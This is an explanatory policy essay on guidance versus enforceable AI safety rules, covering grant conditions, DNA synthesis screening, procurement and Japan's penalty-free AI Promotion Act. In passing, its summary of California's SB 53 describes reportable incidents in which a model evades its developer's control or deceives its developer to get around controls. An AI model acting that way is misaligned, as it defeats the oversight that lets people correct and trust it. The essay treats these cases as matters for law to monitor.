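# Guidance or enforcement in national AI safety policy, and what audits, certification and licensing would require

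## What separates guidance from an enforceable safety rule?

AI safety policy aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Governments can publish voluntary advice, pass laws backed by inspectors and fines, or choose from many options in between. Most have chosen advice. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the official texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Only 22 percent were in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision in force.

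### The instruments

Soft law is official guidance, principles or agreements that state what should be done but carry no legal penalty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and human rights in Europe, is soft law because its signatories explicitly made it non-binding. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public body or court can enforce by order, fine or prohibition. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a statute that caps emissions of a pollutant.

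US administrative law distinguishes fairly sharply between guidance and enforceable rules. An agency can make rules with legal effect only under authority delegated by Congress, whereas courts and agencies generally do not treat guidance documents as binding (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Guidance takes much less procedure to issue, but the Supreme Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that an agency's published interpretations "do not have the force and effect of law".

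Funding conditions and voluntary commitments fall near the line between guidance and enforceable rules. A funding condition is a requirement that applies only to those who accept a government grant or contract, as when a firm that sells software to a US agency must meet a cybersecurity standard under the contract. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that a company makes without being legally required to, much as a supermarket might pledge to sell only cage-free eggs.

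The remaining terms concern checking and permission:

- An audit is an outside examination of whether a company does what a law, a standard or its own plan requires. An accounting firm's yearly examination of a listed company's books is the familiar case.
- Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a product, system or organization meets a set standard. A food manufacturer, for example, can obtain a certificate under ISO 22000, an international standard for managing food safety.
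- Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent. A national accreditation body might assess the firm that issues the food-safety certificates.
- A license is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. A doctor who practises medicine without one commits an offence.

According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, an examination by an outside consultant whom the company controls still counts as the company checking itself, and a certificate does not in itself provide any legal guarantee. The certifier may also lack official backing, since accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). A certificate works as a license only if a law forbids the activity without it. The official label doesn't reliably show whether such a law exists,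 because the US statutory definition of "license", in the text from the government's publisher, GPO, also includes certificates, approvals and registrations.

### What the AI laws cover

Several US laws on AI safety cover only the largest models and the gravest harms, and they share much of their vocabulary with California's SB 53, a statute of September 2025. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training on top of the original run. Computing power is a convenient stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

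Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime. A frontier AI framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

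### From asking to forbidding

The table sets out the main powers a government can use on a company, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Power | Who must hold it | Is legislation normally needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Any ministry, agency or head of government | No |
| Attach conditions to money | The body that awards the grant or contract | A budget and general spending powers, but seldom a new safety law |
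| Require publication | A legislature, or an agency with delegated rule-making power | Yes |
| Demand documents | An agency with a subpoena or similar power, backed by a court | Yes |
| Inspect | An agency with a legal right of access | Yes, unless the company consents |
| Order a correction | An agency or court with jurisdiction over the company | Yes |
| Fine | An agency or court, for breach of an existing duty | Yes |
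| Withhold permission | A licensing authority | Yes: a law must first make the unlicensed activity unlawful |

A government can ask companies to act, or pay them to, without much new law, but it needs a legislature's authority for almost everything else. In the United States, the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* bars agencies from requiring a report, carrying out an inspection or making any other investigative demand "except as authorized by law". Another section applies the same condition to penalties and substantive rules. The power to compel documents or testimony must likewise come from Congress, which grants it to particular agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. If a company contests a lawful demand, a court can order it to comply, and defying that order is contempt. Before a licensing authority starts proceedings to withdraw a license, it must normally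 give the holder written notice and a chance to put things right, unless the breach was wilful or public health or safety requires faster action.

A president acting alone is therefore mostly limited to the measures at the top of the table. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, the president asked companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government testing up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and ruled out mandatory licensing (Liu 2026, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*).

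The ranking reflects a measure's legal force, not how much it hurts. A company may fear losing a large defence contract more than a modest fine.

### Why some laws are soft and some guidelines bind

An enforceable rule needs a clear duty, a way to detect breaches, a sanction, and a body with the power to impose it. A text can have some of these without the others. Abbott and colleagues similarly score international agreements on three separate dimensions: obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how exactly the text defines the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret and apply it). The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding, but most of its commitments were general exhortations, and no independent institution had authority to interpret or apply them. The Helsinki Final Act was more precise but not legally binding.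 Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could still test whether states comply more with agreements that score higher.

AI rules show the same gaps. Schwab and colleagues examined 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents and found that 19 attach no consequence to a failure to report. They also argue that a duty to report "promptly" or "without undue delay", as many of the provisions require, sets no deadline and so has no point at which anyone can breach it. Only four of the 31 AI-specific institutions in their sample have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. An entire statute can also lack penalties, as Japan's AI Promotion Act does.

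Guidance also often becomes enforceable. The US Cybersecurity Framework began in 2014 as voluntary advice from NIST, the federal standards institute. In 2016 officials reorganized federal agencies' yearly security audits around its categories. A 2017 executive order and budget-office memo then gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Contractors followed because procurement rules required it. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programs matched a recognized framework. Liu presents this history as a model for AI, though the framework remains voluntary for most private infrastructure.

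A regulator's existing power over a company can also give guidance some of the force of a rule. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued AI guidance in 2026 that is formally non-binding, but an expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that a bank ignoring it risks losing its license.

Courts can also make guidance enforceable, but more slowly. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result, and US courts rely heavily on industry standards to decide what was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) counts the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 among those standards, so a developer that falls short of them might be liable even though they were voluntary. It is unclear how far judges will accept this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such liability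 America's default way of governing frontier AI, but predicts that courts will work out the specifics case by case unless legislatures step in.

Directors' duties could have a comparable effect. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the board of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A widely accepted AI guideline might help show which risks a board should have been monitoring.

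Legislators can also deliberately make guidance binding. They can write a technical standard into law by reference, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends for AI. SB 53 takes an unusual approach by letting California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal document, failing to meet it violates California law.

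Voluntary guidance does not become binding by itself. The Obama administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and meant to turn it into law. Industry called the 2015 draft bill excessive, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu's explanation is that the government could use budgets and contracts for cybersecurity but had no similar leverage over the private companies that collect consumer data. Liu thinks the government does have this leverage for AI because it buys so much of it. That seems right for the products it buys, but it is less clear that a purchasing officer could set terms for how a company trains its next model.

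### The case for soft law

The usual argument for guidance is speed. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* points out that agencies can issue guidance faster and in far greater volume than binding rules, though with less accountability. AI legislation can be out of date before it leaves committee. Guidance is also easier to correct, which matters a lot when nobody is sure which safety tests work.

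Agencies also often lack people who understand the technology as well as the companies do, and a voluntary scheme lets officials learn from those companies before writing anything into law. Companies may share better information under such a scheme too. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database deliberately separate reporting from punishment, on the theory that people disclose more when disclosure carries no penalty.

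A statute can be written to have some of these advantages. SB 53, for example, requires a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes, though the legislature still has to enact them.

### The case for binding rules

The main argument for enforceable rules is competitive pressure. Suppose two developers are racing to release similar models, and one delays its release by three months for safety tests. It pays for the tests and may lose customers to the other. Both might prefer that everyone test, but neither gains by going first. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. The rule has to cover all serious competitors, which is hard for a country whose AI comes from foreign companies.

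Marchant, a leading advocate of soft law, accepts that it has limits. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* observes that guidelines work better when companies have their own reasons to follow them, such as making products compatible or protecting a reputation, and less well when they hurt profits. His *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the "good guys" tend to comply while the others do not, and that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. Marchant still prefers soft law on balance, as the least bad option for a technology that changes so fast.

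Private information makes the problem worse, because outsiders mostly know only what a developer chooses to publish about its test results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how AI companies write their own commitments, define the risks, pick the criteria for judging success and revise the text on their own. Being easy to revise is an advantage of soft law, but it also lets a company loosen a promise when it becomes inconvenient. One reason California's legislature gave for SB 53 was that, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

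A customer who distrusts a model can refuse to buy it, but that does not protect anyone from a pathogen that someone else makes with its help. Lawsuits afterwards are also weak protection when the damage is very large, because a company cannot pay out more than it and its insurers have. Losses beyond that amount give it no financial reason to be careful.

These arguments are strongest where precaution is expensive and third parties bear the risk. They provide little support for binding rules on, for example, a common format for documenting models, which developers may adopt for their own convenience.

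### Acting too early or too late

Timing is a problem for supporters of both guidance and enforcement. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. A technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but by the time the harms are plain, people depend on it and it is hard to change. An early AI law may require the wrong tests and burden companies without any benefit, while a late one may come after an irreversible disaster.

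One compromise is to require disclosure first and regulate conduct later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as structured transparency that builds the evidence for future regulation. This approach suits harms that appear on a small scale first better than it suits a sudden catastrophe. Of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report under SB 53, three involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. The fourth can come before any harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most of the advance warning therefore has to come from the risk assessments that large developers must summarize when they release a model, and the developers design those assessments themselves.

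## What safety duties can a government enforce through research funding?

A government can attach almost any lawful safety duty to a research grant, but the duty binds only those who take the money. According to *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), US federal agencies committed more than $239.5 billion in 2024 through discretionary grants, in which the agency chooses the recipients. Very few of the grant notices the paper examined set any condition on AI. US research funding has a much more developed safety condition for synthetic DNA. That condition recently gained inspections and penalties, but it still does not cover privately funded buyers.

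### From funding notice to penalty

Every grant program rests on a statute. Federal regulations rank below the statute, and agency guidance and the terms of the individual grant rank below the regulations, according to CRS's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), a note by Congress's research service. An agency can write a safety condition itself if it stays within the statute and the regulations. The condition then usually passes through five stages:

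1. The agency publishes a notice of funding opportunity, which describes the program and sets out who may apply, how reviewers will judge applications and what recipients may not do with the money.
2. Reviewers score the applications. A safety expectation in the program description can work as a requirement here, because applicants earn points for meeting the program's objectives. In a NIST grant for laser-made maps of building interiors, the description asked applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely, while the scoring section mentioned only the program's goals in general.
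3. The winner accepts an award whose terms include the conditions. The agency can set extra ones for a recipient with a poor compliance record.
4. The recipient reports on its spending and progress, and the agency may visit. Agencies tend to look for fraud and seldom review performance in depth.
5. If the recipient breaks a condition, the agency can hold back payments, refuse to cover a cost, suspend or end the award, or start proceedings to exclude the recipient from federal funding. It can also demand money back, though agencies rarely do.

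A recipient that knowingly breaks a condition while asking for payment may also have defrauded the government. Under the False Claims Act, it can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The breach has to matter to the government's decision to pay, so an agency has good reason to state in the funding terms that payment depends on compliance. Whistleblowers can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which helps when officials cannot see inside a laboratory. Defendants now argue that these private suits are unconstitutional. Most district courts have disagreed, but one federal judge in Florida accepted the argument, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter *True Facts About False Claims* (2026).

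Agencies can rarely add a duty once funding has begun, because a grant is an agreement and the recipient has consented only to its terms. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state its conditions on grants to states unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is accepting.

An agency can enforce a safety duty through a grant only if the grant's terms include it. Public housing officials used crime prevention grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development to buy security cameras, and some then used facial recognition and recorded video to track tenants and build eviction cases. When members of Congress demanded that the department step in, it replied that the officials had broken no rule, because the grant program banned neither AI tools nor other uses of the cameras. The department then banned automated surveillance in future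 grants. Writing such terms is harder for an agency that funds AI research, because it must guess what a system will be able to do several years into the award.

### How often grants set conditions on AI

To find out how agencies use this power, Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 funding notices that US agencies outside defence and intelligence posted on Grants.gov, the federal grants portal, between 2009 and 2024. They searched the full texts for 13 terms taken from the government's definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 notices. After they read the matches and discarded irrelevant ones, such as a mention in a standard appendix, 407 notices remained that funded AI or encouraged its use, about 1 percent of the sample.

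Only nine of the 407 notices contained a condition or review criterion specific to AI. Agencies promoted AI far more often, suggesting it in 109 notices as a tool for projects about something else, such as using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. Another 25 notices involved settings such as policing, education or healthcare, where federal policy might have required extra checks if an agency had been using the AI itself.

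The nine notices either required applicants to disclose something about their AI or discouraged its use. A 2018 Justice Department program for tools against human trafficking required recipients to submit their prototypes for outside auditing. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box" methods for treating water pollution, and the Library of Congress barred generative AI from the teaching materials it paid for. One State Department notice restricted AI projects partly because the department had no expert who could assess them. None of the conditions the study describes addresses catastrophic risk.

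The count probably understates what agencies do. Uploading the full notice to Grants.gov is generally optional, and the sample leaves out the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two of the main funders of research. Their notices are an obvious place to look for conditions on building AI, so the study is more informative about grants for public services than about basic research. It also ends in 2024, so it misses a January 2025 notice in which the Justice Department asked applicants to identify safety and rights risks from their use of AI.

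The lack of conditions on grants was partly deliberate. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, required agencies to manage the risks of their own AI. It expressly exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked it to include them. The 2025 policy that replaced this one also leaves grants out. Bateyko and Levy accept that AI's part in many projects may be too small to justify more oversight. That argument is reasonable for the notice about spina bifida research, which only suggested machine learning, but weaker for a program to predict which parolees will reoffend.

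### What national research programs require

National AI research programs mostly treat safety as a subject to study. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness, and recommended that the next national AI research plan prioritize these fields. A university that wins such a grant has to do the research it proposed, but the grant does not oblige it to test its own models for dangerous abilities. The Action Plan did recommend one general duty for federally funded researchers, which was to disclose the non-sensitive, non-proprietary datasets their AI models use.

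The Genesis Mission has stricter terms. The administration launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI and other emerging technologies (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). In July 2026, it announced more than $5 billion for the Mission. The founding executive order directs the Department of Energy to vet outside partners before they use the Mission's resources. Partners must also meet uniform cybersecurity standards and comply with export controls, privacy law and classification rules. These terms protect government data, models and computers from theft or misuse. A company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model it trained elsewhere with its own money.

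The European Union examines the project itself. Under Horizon Europe, its research program for 2021 to 2027, applicants complete an ethics self-assessment. In the section on AI, they state, for example, whether a system could discriminate against people or replace human decisions. The European Commission screens the proposals and sends those with serious or complex issues to ethics experts. The experts can set requirements that become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can check compliance while the project runs. The Commission must reject or end a project that it finds ethically unacceptable, and it can reduce the grant if the recipient breaches the agreement.

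This means that someone other than the researcher asks about harm before the EU pays out any money. But the review starts from the applicant's own description of the risks. It was also designed for projects with a fixed plan, whereas general-purpose models often turn out to have abilities that their developers did not predict.

### The synthetic DNA rule

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus in the same way. Suppliers can screen for this by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening has become a higher political priority because of worries that AI will make it easier to design or build pathogens.

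The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, and the industry turned it into its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then made screening a condition of research funding. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out the practices suppliers had to follow and gave agencies 180 days to start requiring funding recipients to buy only from suppliers that complied.

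The proof of compliance was weak. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025) explains that from April 26, 2025, grant recipients were to buy only from suppliers that attested to following the framework, and that a buyer could confirm this by looking for the statement on a supplier's website. Some institutions went further than the government asked. Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the rule to all the university's life sciences research, whoever paid for it. One purchasing rule is simpler to run than two, so a funding condition can spread within an institution even where no law requires it.

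Nine days after the start date of the framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, then told readers of its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* to wait for a new version. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation. The replacement framework appeared on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the president's deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027.

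| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Screening by a NIST-verified screener, and a place on a public federal list |
| Testing | None by the government | NIST tests screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report them directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
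| Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory | Covers their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions offline |
| Privately funded buyers | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, and keep their records for at least eight years. A funding recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit working on nuclear and biological threats. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid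 Synthesis Screening*, from a research-training provider, describes the main change as a move from self-attestation to verification.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed that change but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, leaving those already in laboratories open to misuse, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. All three comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Science*.

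A larger gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that screen nothing. Suppliers with federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that do. A funding condition removes that competitive pressure in only part of the market.

Campaigners have therefore pressed for a statute. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Congress to write the funding requirement into law and support screening beyond federally funded work. An earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, proposed mandatory standards, according to ARI (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that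 in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in an open letter for mandatory screening. AI companies may find it easier to support binding rules on another industry, though the DNA manufacturers who signed were asking for rules on themselves.

The current proposals are two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. If the bills aren't enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

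Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. A statute covering the whole market should have a stronger effect of this kind than a condition on grant recipients. It would also be harder to undo. The 2024 framework lasted about a year before a new president ordered its replacement, and a later administration could revise the 2026 policy just as easily.

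### Reaching AI developers through contracts

Investors and customers pay for most frontier model training, so a leading developer loses little by not applying for a grant and thereby avoiding its conditions. University researchers, who mostly work with far smaller budgets, would have to meet those conditions instead.

The DNA rule suggests a way to reach companies that receive no grants, because it changes suppliers' behaviour by placing a duty on their customers. A government could similarly require grant recipients who use AI models to choose ones from developers with verified safety practices. How well this worked would depend on how much the developer needed those customers. Grant recipients probably matter much less to a large AI company than laboratories do to a firm that sells them DNA, so the researchers might lose access to the best tools without changing the company's behaviour.

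The government can impose duties directly on the leading developers through procurement, because it buys from them. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same month President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Contracts had to make the vendor pay to remove a model if the agency ended the deal for non-compliance. A safety requirement could use the same kind of clause, although the order was not aimed at catastrophic risk.

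OMB requires more of AI that agencies buy for high-impact uses than of similar AI funded by a grant. The agency must assess the likely effects, test the system before using it, monitor it afterwards and consult the people it affects. No government-wide rule requires the same of a city police force that buys a comparable system with a federal grant. An agency might label a purchase as a grant to avoid the stricter rules. Courts have corrected misclassified awards, but only when someone with a legal injury sued.

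Contract terms usually cover what the government buys. A developer can sell agencies a specially configured model and offer a different one to everyone else, as Anthropic did in 2025 with versions of Claude for national security customers. To affect the public product, a contract would have to cover the company's general practices, such as how it tests all its models before release. The company would then weigh the contract's value against the cost of changing those practices across its whole business. Executive Order 14409 does not make submitting models for testing a condition of federal contracts.

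### Funding as pressure against state AI laws

The federal government can also use grants to discourage state regulation. The Action Plan advised agencies with AI-related funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit awards where state rules might make the money less effective. It also said the government should not interfere with prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not specify which laws those were.

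An executive order of December 2025 told agencies to work out whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state not enacting AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. A state that already had such a law would have to agree not to enforce it while it received the money. Federal preemption would displace the state's law, whereas under this arrangement the state could keep enforcing it by giving up the grant. Giving up the grant may be much harder for a poor state than for California.

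The courts limit the conditions that can be attached to federal funding. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a low drinking age, partly because the condition served road safety, one of the main purposes of the spending. A condition about AI law is therefore easier to defend on a grant for AI research than on one for rural clinics. An agency also needs authority from Congress to impose the condition, and the order could not supply that authority.

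### A wider power to end grants

In May 2026 OMB and 41 other agencies proposed new government-wide grant rules that would give agencies more power over every recipient. Under the existing rules, an agency may end an award, where the law allows, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The proposal would let an agency end an award whenever it decides that doing so is in the agency's interest. Agencies could also suspend an award for up to 90 days on the same ground, according to *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

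An agency with this power could stop a worrying AI project without proving that the researchers had broken any term. It might also find it easier to add duties later, since a recipient who refused a new safety request would risk losing the rest of the money. But the agency could also end a project that had met every safety condition. The second Trump administration has already terminated billions of dollars in awards, often because they did not fit its policies. A laboratory that can lose its grant even if it complies has less reason to invest in expensive safeguards, and a university may hesitate to hire safety staff whose salaries depend on the award.

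The proposal would also bring political priorities into the choice of projects. Senior appointees would review applications, and discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Depending on the president, those priorities could include strict testing of AI systems or opposition to it.

The rules' legal status is part of the dispute. The existing text is labeled guidance, although at least 35 departments and agencies have adopted it as regulation. CRS's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) explains that OMB's proposal would replace this guidance with a single regulation. In July 2026, Senate Democrats asked OMB to withdraw the plan, arguing that it exceeded the office's authority and weakened Congress's control of spending, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants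 and Agreements*. OMB had aimed to finish the rule by October 1, 2026. Congress could override any final version by statute.

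## How does a national AI safety policy without penalties work?

A grant condition applies only to people who accept the grant. Japan, Britain and the US federal government also have safety policies that cover AI developers whether or not they take public money, and none of these policies carries a penalty of its own. Officials can publish guidelines, offer advice, test a company's models if it agrees, and try to embarrass companies that refuse. Japan put this approach into law in 2025. By November 2026, Japanese officials were drafting penalties after some companies had declined to cooperate with government investigations.

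### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025, and it came fully into force on September 1. Its purpose is mainly economic. Japan ranked 12th in the world for private AI investment in Stanford University's 2024 index, and the government wanted to make it the "most AI-friendly country", according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Most of the Act's duties fall on the state, which must support research, share computing facilities and datasets, train specialists and use AI in its own offices.

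The English text of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) addresses safety in only a few places. Article 3 acknowledges that people can use AI in ways that assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and calls for transparency in response. Under Article 13, the government is to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it studies AI trends, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives advice based on its findings. The Act has no threshold for computing power or capability, so it applies equally to a shop's chatbot and a frontier model.

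The Act also created an AI Strategy Headquarters within the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it and every other minister belongs to it. It drafts the national AI plan and coordinates the ministries, which gives it considerable political influence, but it is not a regulator and has no inspectors.

The practical detail is in three documents:

- The Headquarters issued guidelines under the Act on December 19, 2025. They apply to foreign companies that serve Japan as well as to Japanese ones. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the guidelines never define the "appropriateness" they are meant to ensure. They encourage companies to assess risks in proportion to the likely harm, explain where training data came from, guard against unlawful use, and run a management system based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI.
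- The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan four days later. Hamamoto, in *¥1 Trillion and AI Agents*, a consultancy's blog post, puts its scale at more than ¥1 trillion, or roughly $6 billion.
- The industry and communications ministries issued version 1.2 of their AI business guidelines in March 2026. This series began in 2024, before the Act, and gives separate advice to companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their own business.

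Officials have been able to revise these documents quickly. In June 2026, six months after the Basic Plan, the government published a draft revision that gave more attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. An expert group began reworking the business guidelines' section on risks in August. But officials did not publish their briefing papers for the group's first three meetings, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The government has also kept adding advice on new subjects. In draft rules on intellectual property, it urges developers to disclose how they collect training data, again without legal force, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

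### What Japanese officials can do to a company

| Power | Basis in the Act | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish guidelines | Article 13 | No legal consequence |
| Investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights | Article 16 | Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate, but sets no penalty |
| Give guidance or advice | Article 16 | The company can ignore it |
| Ask a company for information or other help | Articles 16 and 25 | The company can decline |
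| Make findings public | Not spelled out; Article 16 allows "other necessary measures" | The company may suffer bad publicity |
| Compel documents, enter premises, order changes, fine, or block a release | None | The government has no such power under the Act |

Lawyers differ on how strict the duty to cooperate is. The Future of Privacy Forum treats it as a duty to make reasonable efforts, a common device in Japanese legislation. In the English translation, however, businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI productively but "must cooperate" with government measures. The stricter reading would help officials only a little, because the Act has no penalty under either reading.

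The government's power to name companies publicly is also uncertain. While the bill was before the Diet, Japanese media reported that the government would be able to expose companies responsible for serious infringements. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, a one-page official summary, lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice. But the Act has no article on when officials may name a company, and Clifford Chance found no mention of public naming in the December guidelines. Officials can probably publish what they learn, but the Act gives companies no procedure for contesting being named or for challenging the facts beforehand.

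### Grok, and the companies that did not cooperate

Japan's government made its best-known attempt to influence a named company in January 2026. Users of Grok, an AI service on the social network X, were making fake sexual images of real people, and the Cabinet Office asked X Corp to improve the service immediately. On January 16, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the company had not replied and that the government would consider "all possible options, including legal measures", according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported that guidance under the AI law might follow if nothing improved, so at that stage Japan had not yet used the Act's formal power to give advice.

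xAI, the company that develops Grok, did change the service. It announced late on January 14 that it had restricted the editing of pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). That was two days before Onoda spoke, and several other governments were already investigating. It is therefore hard to give Japan's request much of the credit. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) observed at the time that the lack of penalties largely confined Japan to investigating and issuing guidance.

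An outline that a Cabinet Office working group produced on November 18, 2026 gives more direct evidence of weakness. Some businesses had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The working group identified neither the businesses nor the investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refusals came from large foreign developers or small domestic firms, or whether the missing information concerned a serious danger. But if the threat of bad publicity is supposed to make companies cooperate, these were natural cases in which to use it.

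### If a developer refuses in Japan

Suppose a developer will not let Japan's AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI models, examine a new model. Or suppose the institute finds that the model can break into a power company's systems, and the developer decides to release it anyway. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government cannot delay the release, but it can write to the developer, advise it to wait, warn power companies and perhaps tell the public.

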